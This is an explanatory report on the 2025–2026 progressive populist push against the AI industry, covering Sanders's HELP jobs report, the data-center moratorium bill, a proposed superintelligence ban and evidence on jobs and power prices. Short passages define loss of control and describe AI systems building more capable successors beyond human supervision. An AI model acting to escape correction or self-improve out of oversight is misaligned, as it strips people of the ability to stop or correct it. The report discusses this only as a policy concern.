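# The progressive populist turn against AI, 2025–2026, and its effect on frontier safety advocacy

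## What is the progressive populist critique of AI, and how did it arise?

Between October 2025 and December 2026, a group of left-wing politicians in the United States, led by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, built a political case against the AI industry. They argue that a few billionaires are developing a technology that will take people's jobs, raise their electricity bills and further concentrate wealth and power, and that the public has had no say. The case began as an argument about work, but within a year it included calls for a national halt to data-center construction and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

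The word "populist" fits because the argument sets working people against a small, very rich elite, and some of the people who make it call themselves populists. Republicans have a version too. A March 2026 Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, described populists in both parties trying to rein in AI, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

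### What the critics argue

Sanders (2026) gave the fullest statement of the left's case in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate floor speech on February 25. He asked who is pushing AI, who will benefit and who will get hurt. He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel as the people pushing it, and argued that they invest in AI because it will multiply their wealth and power.

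Sanders took his evidence about jobs largely from the industry itself. He quoted Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and OpenAI's goal, stated in its charter, of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He concluded that the companies want to replace workers in general. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because executives who are raising money have reason to exaggerate what their products will do. Sanders granted that they might be exaggerating, but thought that "we should listen carefully" to them.

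An older grievance about pay underlies the forecast. Sanders's staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee (HELP) described it in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), hereafter the HELP report. Since 1973, they wrote, productivity has risen by 150% while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. (The wage series covers the weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees, so it excludes managers and employer-paid benefits.) The staff expect AI to widen that gap by giving companies what they call "artificial labor", a substitute workforce of software and machines. Using ChatGPT, they estimated that nearly 100 million US jobs could disappear within ten years. But they also insisted that the outcome is not inevitable, because executives are making the choices now and Congress could make different ones, such as a 32-hour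 week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and seats for workers on company boards.

Many voters first encounter the critique through the issue of electricity. In his February speech, Sanders said a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana would use as much power as 1.2 million homes. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, his partner on the data-center bill, listed rising electric bills among the harms that people already suffer. She also cited immigration authorities' use of AI to surveil Americans, as well as sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children. She blamed all of these harms on the absence of federal law.

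The complaint about democracy links the others. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, Sanders asked whether Americans were comfortable with very rich men shaping the future "without any democratic input or oversight". He has repeatedly described a pause as a way to give democracy time to catch up. By December 2026 he was also blaming money in politics. In a speech covered by Newsweek in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he urged Congress to stand up to the industry's campaign contributions and lobbying.

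Sanders also wrote early on, in the Guardian op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, of a real fear that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He gave the same warning near the start of the February speech, but discussed it at length only after long passages on jobs, work as a source of meaning, and teenagers who befriend chatbots.

### The terms

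A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. For the largest models, that computing power is in data centers, so a politician who wants to slow AI might begin with construction permits. A proposal to limit construction can appeal both to people worried about their power bills and to people worried about the technology itself.

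Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. Superintelligence, as usually defined, is beyond today's frontier, but Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower threshold that includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Existential risk is the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses power over its future. Either can exist without the other, though people often conflate them. An engineered pandemic might threaten humanity's survival without any AI system escaping human control, and an uncontrollable system with little power might do only local damage. In his speeches, Sanders took up a fear that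 combines the two, that nobody will be able to stop an AI system capable enough to take control of humanity's future.

### From local meetings to the Senate floor

Opposition to data centers began before any national politician took it up. On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, to object to a billion-dollar project. More than a hundred spoke against it, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. Residents talked mostly about water, power and the character of the place. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the township then adopted a six-month moratorium and the developer withdrew.

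A month later the environmental organization Food & Water Watch asked for the same thing nationally. In *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025), it described itself as likely the first national group to do so. Mitch Jones, who runs its policy work, told the Washington Post that people had mostly dismissed the idea out of hand. But more than 230 groups had signed on by early December (*230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025), and more than 520 by the following June (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

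Sanders had different reasons for supporting the moratorium. When he endorsed it in December 2025, he spoke about employment and children's development and did not mention the climate, Davidson (2025) noted in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* for E&E News. He had adopted an environmental demand as a way to slow the development of AI. Two months later, when Denver's mayor announced a local moratorium, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had first seen his proposal as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea".

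The main events, in order:

- **October 6, 2025:** Sanders's committee staff publish the HELP report on AI and jobs.
- **October 23, 2025:** Food & Water Watch calls for a national data-center moratorium.
- **December 16, 2025:** Sanders endorses a moratorium, probably the first member of Congress to do so.
- **March 25, 2026:** Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce the AI Data Center Moratorium Act.
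- **June 24, 2026:** Ocasio-Cortez introduces the House version, with nine cosponsors.
- **August 2026:** Sanders writes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding them of their own past commitments to pause.
- **September 3, 2026:** Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence.
- **September 23, 2026:** Sanders and Casar unveil the bill.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
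- **December 2, 2026:** Sanders declares AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor.

The declaration had no legal force. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Fortune), and no vote followed the speech.

### The politicians

Sanders, 85, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats and has twice run for president. He has gone further than his allies at almost every step. When he announced the superintelligence bill, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

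Casar, a former labor organizer from Texas, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members. He gave the movement its label. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, Politico, 2026) quotes him urging Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people, who he said know in their gut that AI will turn billionaires into trillionaires and leave millions of Americans poorer. He has also proposed a tax on large AI companies to protect workers from mass unemployment.

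Ocasio-Cortez leads the data-center moratorium bill in the House but has not endorsed Sanders's call to halt AI technology itself. When Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about that call in August 2026, her chief of staff pointed to the bill and declined to comment on the wider halt, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Ro Khanna, whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley, shares the progressive populist critique but has had doubts about a moratorium. Appearing with Sanders in California, he warned of a "new gilded age" run by tech billionaires, in remarks republished by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *'Slow this thing down'*. In April 2026 he did not support the moratorium, and told the National Press Club that he was neither an accelerationist nor a doomer but an "AI democratist", as Broadband Breakfast reported in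 *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026). By August he had moved partway toward that position, backing a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. His *Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026) would keep data centers at least 2,500 feet from homes and schools.

### What a minority can do

All of the proposals so far come from politicians who lacked the votes to pass them. Each Senate committee has a majority staff, hired by the chair, and a minority staff, hired by the ranking member, who is the committee's senior senator from the minority party. Minority staff reports are written by the ranking member's aides, and the committee does not vote on them. The HELP report therefore represents the views of Sanders's office, not those of the Senate.

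Similarly, a bill from the minority has poor prospects because the majority decides which bills get hearings and votes. One forecaster quoted by Understanding AI gave the moratorium a "less than zero" chance of passing. Such a bill can still help its sponsors by giving scattered groups one demand to rally around and forcing colleagues to take a position or visibly avoid one. It can also make a milder law look like the safe choice. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, made that point to the Washington Post in March, warning that if the White House failed to get the light regulation it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

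Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers, and Gioino expects him to return as chair of the HELP Committee with the power to hold hearings. But the Senate sent the September bill to its Commerce Committee, which Sanders will not run, and any bill that passes will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The Associated Press noted in its report on the bill for Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

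### The safety advocates, and the dispute

Frontier safety advocates are people and groups who mainly want to prevent the most capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. They are separate from the populists, far fewer in number, and have been concerned with AI for longer. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about advanced AI in the early 2000s, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, now share his concern. According to Understanding AI, safety advocates for most of that time preferred doing technical research and persuading elites to campaigning publicly. The journalist Alys Key called this approach "an inside game".

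On March 21, 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what was then the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25, and a zoning dispute in Howell Township had drawn more people than the march. The head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had chosen a demand that he thought the leaders and employees of AI companies could accept, rather than one that would attract the largest possible crowd. Several of the marchers were still delighted to have Sanders on their side.

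Safety advocates understandably see hope in Sanders, who can reach voters they never could and has been talking more about their concern. Before the December speech, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders would cite Hinton and Bengio in arguing that the stakes extend beyond the economy to human survival. Even the data-center bill, which most people associate with power and water, opens with a finding that experts have warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI.

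But the concern can also fade as a proposal passes from one office to another. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium in March, they wanted safeguards against products that threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". A change of wording in a press release is weak evidence, especially as her own statement in both versions refers to the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. Still, such substitutions worry people who care most about loss of control.

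The dispute is over how Congress will respond to the anger that Sanders and his allies have helped organize. It might restrict the most dangerous systems, which it was never likely to do at the request of a few hundred researchers and protesters. Or it might lower power bills, tax AI companies and move data centers away from people's homes, but still let the companies build systems that nobody can control.

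## How sound is the warning that AI could destroy nearly 100 million jobs?

Sanders's biggest number comes from the HELP report, which estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years, more than half the jobs in the country. This is a poor forecast because his staff asked a chatbot which tasks machines could do and then treated the answers as lost jobs. Better evidence supports a narrower worry, that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. AI systems are also improving so quickly that the small job losses so far are a weak guide to the next decade.

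### How the staff arrived at 97 million

The minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department that describes what people do in each occupation. They found detailed task lists for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all, and then worked in four steps:

1. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate each task. The model had to judge whether AI or machines could do the task fully within ten years, partially, only with a human in the loop, or not at all.
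2. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting a core task twice as heavily as a supplemental one.
3. They converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced.
4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people who held the job in 2023, and added up the results.

The table gives some of the main rows. The last column, which is not in the HELP report, is the first number divided by the second.

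| Occupation | Jobs replaced | Share replaced | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,310,372 | 89% | 3.7 million |
| Customer service representatives | 2,462,167 | 83% | 3.0 million |
| Registered nurses | 1,309,563 | 40% | 3.3 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,031,940 | 47% | 2.2 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 992,214 | 64% | 1.6 million |
| Software developers | 920,265 | 54% | 1.7 million |

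The estimate for registered nurses, for example, uses only two numbers, the roughly 3.3 million people who worked in the occupation and the 40% figure derived from the model's ratings. Multiplying them gives 1.3 million jobs lost.

The third step is the weak one. Suppose an occupation has two core tasks and one supplemental task, and a machine can fully do one core task but neither of the others. Core tasks carry two points each and the supplemental task one, so the machine can do two points out of five, or 40%. That doesn't mean 40% of the workers will lose their jobs, because they might all stay and spend more time on the other two tasks. The staff give no formula for turning scores into displaced employees, and they don't say how much a task counts if it still needs a human in the loop. Their weights also ignore time, so a core task that takes five minutes a day counts as much as one that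 takes five hours.

The multiplication leaves out several things that affect whether a hospital would employ fewer nurses. The system, including its mistakes, has to cost less than the nurses it replaces. The hospital also has to adopt it, and adoption is slow. Only a quarter of US workplaces used AI at all in late 2026, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Licensing laws reserve some tasks for nurses. If software takes over the paperwork, the hospital may treat more patients with the same staff, or create jobs that O*NET doesn't yet list.

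Most of these omissions make the estimate too high. The staff do address new work, arguing that AI could take those jobs too. Learning to code wouldn't help a laid-off factory worker if artificial labor also takes the coding job. This is a serious point about very capable AI, but the staff assert it without testing it in their model.

The estimate also depends heavily on robots, because a chatbot can't do physical work such as stocking shelves. Six of the ten occupations with the largest predicted losses involve handling goods or serving people in person, among them cashiers, warehouse laborers and home health aides.

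The staff were fairly candid about these limits, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it described "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, mentioned the ChatGPT-based model but left out the warnings about its limits. The Republican response in Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* argued generally that heavy regulation could give China an advantage, and did not challenge the arithmetic.

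### What companies told their investors

The staff also read earnings calls, securities filings and investor presentations. This material is more persuasive than the model, because a company that plans to employ fewer people can make that decision itself.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. JPMorgan Chase expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Walmart had cut 70,000 jobs in five years as its revenue rose by $150 billion, and it had automated more than half the volume in its fulfillment centers. UnitedHealth was offering buyouts to reduce its workforce by at least 30,000.

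Companies that sell automation were blunter. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, showed investors a slide that listed an "increase in driver wages since 2014" under "the problem". Its competitor Aurora counted "no workers compensation" among the advantages of driverless trucks.

These documents show that large employers want to spend less on labor and expect AI to help, but not that AI caused the layoffs the staff set beside them. Jassy was talking about the future, so he wasn't explaining Amazon's job cuts going back to 2022, and he added that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out". The staff's summary also shortens a UnitedHealth executive's remark to say that AI "will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, which appears later in the HELP report, says that AI will direct them "to the best resource", which means routing calls, not necessarily answering them. JPMorgan's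 10% over five years, in a division that its managers described as leading the bank's use of AI, is far below the rates in the staff's table.

### Rinehart's critique

Three days after the HELP report came out, Will Rinehart (2025) argued in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, that the staff had failed to put 100 million lost jobs in context. Americans leave or lose 4 to 6 million jobs in an ordinary month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade. By that comparison, the jobs lost to AI would equal about a fifth of normal turnover or less.

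This comparison is misleading because most ordinary turnover consists of people leaving jobs that someone else then fills, or moving to other jobs. The staff were estimating how many jobs would disappear. An economy can handle 600 million departures in a decade if it also has about 600 million hires, but if 97 million jobs disappeared and nothing replaced them, most of the people who held them would have no other job to move to.

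Turnover is also less comforting when hiring weakens. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not leaving their old ones any faster. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists found that workers displaced by AI needed about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over were the worst affected.

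Rinehart also complained that the staff had ignored research on AI as an equalizer. In several experiments and workplace studies, AI tools helped the weakest performers most, in fields such as customer support, legal work and software. He is right that the staff should have discussed this work. But a study of how well people perform with AI can't show how many workers employers will want. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that the employment of young workers has fallen notably since 2022 in customer service and software development.

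His most damaging objection is to the method. In 2019 he reviewed earlier forecasts and found that a small change in approach between researchers at Oxford and the consulting firm PwC cut the estimated job losses from 47% to 9%. An estimate that changes that much depends mostly on its assumptions. Sanders's staff published one set of assumptions and no range, so readers can't tell whether a slightly different scoring rule would have given 97 million jobs or 20 million.

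### What has happened to jobs since

By December 2026, fourteen months into the ten years, the national totals showed no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, but the labor market was not strong. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell because about 178,000 people had left the labor force. Brown (2026) showed in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that monthly job growth had been erratic all year, ranging from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March.

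These numbers have simpler explanations than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* pointed to high interest rates and inflation. One economist quoted by Rainey thought that the economy was at or near full employment and that employers were running out of people to hire. In October the Yale Budget Lab had found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

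The employment data look different for people at the start of their careers. The best-known evidence comes from three Stanford economists who use records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for about one in six US workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarized a new revision of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

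The details of the Stanford study fit an AI explanation quite well. The losses came mainly from reduced hiring and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and remained when the economists left out technology firms.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began to open before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs.

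Other researchers disagree about how far the problem extends. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates of the most AI-exposed college majors had a 5 percentage point fall in initial employment and a 13% fall in earnings, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, whether they compared them with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

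Both results can be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates as a whole, which could easily hide trouble in a few majors. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) noted a similar split among studies of the wider workforce, one of which associated exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors. Goldman's researchers took a reasonable middle position in August, finding that the effect on hiring was clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

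The Stanford economists sorted occupations using exposure scores from the same research by OpenAI staff that Sanders's aides built on. Rating tasks therefore seems to help predict where hiring will weaken, but it can't predict how many jobs will be lost.

### Comparing the rates

To reach the staff's figure of 97 million jobs in ten years, AI would have to eliminate about 800,000 a month. That is about 160 times the rate of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. Goldman counted 208,000 of these layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month.

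That comparison understates AI's effect on jobs. As Lichtenberg explained, the count includes a job only if a company announces a layoff and names AI as the reason. It leaves out openings that companies never advertise and jobs they don't refill when people leave. Since the research on young workers points mainly to reduced hiring, the count misses most of what those researchers are measuring.

Layoff figures can also overstate AI's role, because a chief executive may credit AI for a layoff rather than admit that sales are weak. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks layoff announcements, said that companies are moving money from jobs to AI, whether or not AI does the work. His firm recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on work can hardly have shrunk thirtyfold in five months, so the figures must partly reflect what companies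 choose to say.

Other measures avoid the problem of attribution but have problems of their own. Goldman's economists used a model to estimate that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, mostly because employers hired fewer people. But they warned that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

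The highest estimate comes from a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about three times as many credited AI with a promotion, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go.

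| Measure | Jobs a month |
|---|---|
| HELP report's estimate, spread over ten years | 800,000 |
| Dixon's survey, applied to 170 million workers | 120,000 |
| White-collar shortfall, if AI caused all of it after April 2023 | 35,000 |
| Goldman's modeled net loss, June 2026 | 11,000 |
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI | 5,000 |

Even the largest of these figures is about a seventh of what the staff's estimate requires. The bottom rows also leave out the jobs that AI creates outside the industries it disrupts. Goldman estimated that construction jobs connected to data centers were 319,000 above their normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

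### Why past rates may not hold

All of these measurements date from when AI was much less capable than it is now. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the month of the HELP report, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest public model had reached 41.3%.

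The 41% is a share of freelance projects, not of remote jobs. A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a file to deliver, whereas an employee also has to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and answer for the result. The index doesn't cover work such as waiting tables or nursing. Two other leading models scored only about 21%, and even the best one failed on most projects. Still, an employer who tried replacing freelancers with agents in late 2025 would have given up almost at once, but might decide differently now. The Stanford data end in June 2026, too early to reflect such decisions.

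Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, studied decades of data on automation and found that companies mostly wait for a downturn to replace workers with machines. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and held steady while the economy grew. The United States has not had a recession since AI became useful at work, so the calm job market of 2026 may be a poor guide to what companies will do in the next one.

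If the net loss was 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026 and grew at a constant percentage rate, it would have to double about once a year for losses to reach the staff's figure of 97 million by October 2035. By then, employers would be eliminating more than 5 million jobs a month, about as many as Americans now leave for all reasons combined. AI capabilities have grown roughly that fast, but companies, courts and customers have never changed so quickly.

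Even a much smaller number of job losses would be serious. Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, which he has put at about 15 million people over a decade. That is less than a sixth of the staff's figure, and he assumes many of them will find other work. If a good part of those losses came in a single recession, few people would think Sanders had been wrong to warn about them.

### Would the remedies help?

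The merits of most of the HELP report's remedies don't depend on how many jobs AI destroys. Besides the 32-hour week at full pay, the staff want a "robot tax", an excise tax on AI and automation, and would spend the revenue on workers who lose out. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20% of their stock over ten years and let them elect at least 45% of the board. (Sanders proposed his separate tax on AI companies' stock later.) The staff also want to more than double union membership, partly by letting workers form a union as soon as a majority have signed cards. They point to dockworkers and actors, whose unions have already negotiated limits on automation or AI.

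These proposals mainly protect people who already have jobs. Stock, board seats and a union contract do little for a 23-year-old who can't get hired, and a contract that makes layoffs harder could encourage a company to save money by hiring even fewer beginners. The shorter week is the main exception, since employers might need more people to cover the same hours. But paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work raises the cost of each hour by 25%, which gives companies another reason to automate.

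Rinehart concentrated on the robot tax. He doubted that anyone could define a robot in law, citing the factory controllers that companies use on partly manual production lines. He also argued that the tax would be redundant because taxes on profits, capital gains and property already apply to machines. The staff answered this second point well, citing research showing that US tax law already favors equipment over workers, largely because companies can write off the cost of machines early. Ending those write-offs would raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years, by their figures, without requiring a legal definition of a robot. But it would also raise the cost of machinery unrelated to AI.

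Federal law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. The staff would extend this requirement to smaller employers and make companies report when automation is the reason. The proposal is one of the least noticed but may be among the most useful, because it would give Congress more reliable evidence than press announcements, though it wouldn't count jobs that companies never advertise.

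None of the remedies would limit AI systems' capabilities, and the staff never mentioned loss of control, though they came close twice. In a table of companies adopting artificial labor, they quoted Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". In discussing job losses among software engineers, they also wrote that the engineers are now creating their own replacements, "who in turn could create their own replacements". Many frontier safety advocates fear the same process because AI systems would build more capable successors while people understood and supervised less and less of the work.

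## What would a halt to data-center construction do?

Unlike the HELP report's remedies, a halt to data-center construction might slow the development of frontier AI. Each year of a halt would probably delay the most capable models by a few months. A halt would also hurt the economy. Under Sanders's bill, it would continue until Congress passed laws on matters as different as product safety and union apprenticeships. Local opponents are right about some of the harms of data centers, but Congress and the states could deal with most of them without stopping construction everywhere.

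### What the bill would ban

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. Half-finished projects would stop, but data centers already operating could keep running.

The text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders treats a site as an AI data center if it meets either of these tests:

- The operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
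- It can draw more than 20 megawatts of power, and its equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

A server rack is a cabinet that holds a stack of computers. Twenty kilowatts is about what 16 average American homes use, and 20 megawatts would power a thousand 20-kilowatt racks if none of it went to cooling. AI chips use more electricity and give off more heat than ordinary servers, so an inspector can treat dense power supplies and liquid-cooling pipes as signs of AI work without examining the software. Connected sites under the same control count as one, so a company can't stay below the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

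The signs aren't reliable, however. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, pointed out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that business and cloud data centers can have the same equipment. AI made up only about a quarter of data-center work in 2025, and the rest included streaming, shopping and banking. The bill also doesn't define "at scale", so a university with a modest cluster of AI chips couldn't be sure whether the law let it add more.

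The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". An operator can get much more computing power out of the same building by replacing old chips with new ones. If that counts as an upgrade, the moratorium would come close to freezing the country's AI computing power. If it doesn't, companies could keep adding computing power for some time without new construction. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office describes the ban as covering the "expansion of existing data centers", which suggests that replacing chips would be allowed.

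The bill would let the Secretary of Energy enforce the construction ban by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine for breaking the ban. The secretary would also have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its water and energy use, noise, emissions, wages and deals with governments and utilities.

Ocasio-Cortez's version, H.R. 9442, contains the same ban, definition and conditions, and repeats the March estimate of Elon Musk's fortune, $826.6 billion. It also keeps the condition about "the future of humanity", so the change of wording in her press release does not appear in the bill. The practical difference is that the Senate bill went only to the Commerce Committee, while the House bill is officially listed under both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, either of which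 could hold it up.

### What would end the halt

The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and that met all of these conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products before their release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from the economic gains, with policies to prevent job displacement and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
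- New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities affected by a data center can approve or reject it.
- New data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

Only the bill's requirement for federal review deals directly with loss of control. It resembles the rule that drugmakers must show a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But an unsold drug can do little harm to the public, whereas a company could train a dangerous AI system and use it internally for months, perhaps to develop the next one, without releasing it. The bill doesn't require a review at that stage.

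Other conditions set a standard that hardly any law could meet. Congress can provide retraining or insurance for laid-off workers, but it can't "ensure" that AI displaces nobody. In practice, Congress would decide for itself whether it had done enough, since it would write the law that ended the moratorium. It could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind a later one. The list therefore works better as a bargaining position than as a legal constraint.

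The Secretary of Commerce would also have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover every subject on the list, including community approval and union labor. The export ban would start immediately, before the United States had passed any such laws itself, and would probably cut off close allies as well as rivals.

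### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects they will use 11.8% in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. Ocasio-Cortez says construction has already inflated electricity bills in communities across the country. Economists disagree about whether data centers had raised household electricity prices by 2024, but there is stronger evidence that they will raise them in the next few years.

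A big new customer can raise or lower electricity prices. A utility has to pay for its power lines no matter how much electricity they carry, so when it sells more, it can spread that cost over more customers. But if power is scarce, grid operators have to use more expensive plants, and in wholesale markets the most expensive plant running usually sets the price for all of them.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because developers prefer places where they expect cheap power. The study therefore uses an instrumental-variables method, which tries to isolate data-center growth unrelated to expected prices. It found that residential prices fell by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in data-center capacity. Between 2019 and 2024, the average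 household lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which by this estimate lowered its rates by 6%.

MIT researchers who studied utility data from 2010 to 2024 reached the opposite conclusion. The arrival of data centers raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The increase across customers was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, while customer-owned cooperatives showed no increase. The effect seems to depend heavily on the rules for who pays when a utility's costs rise.

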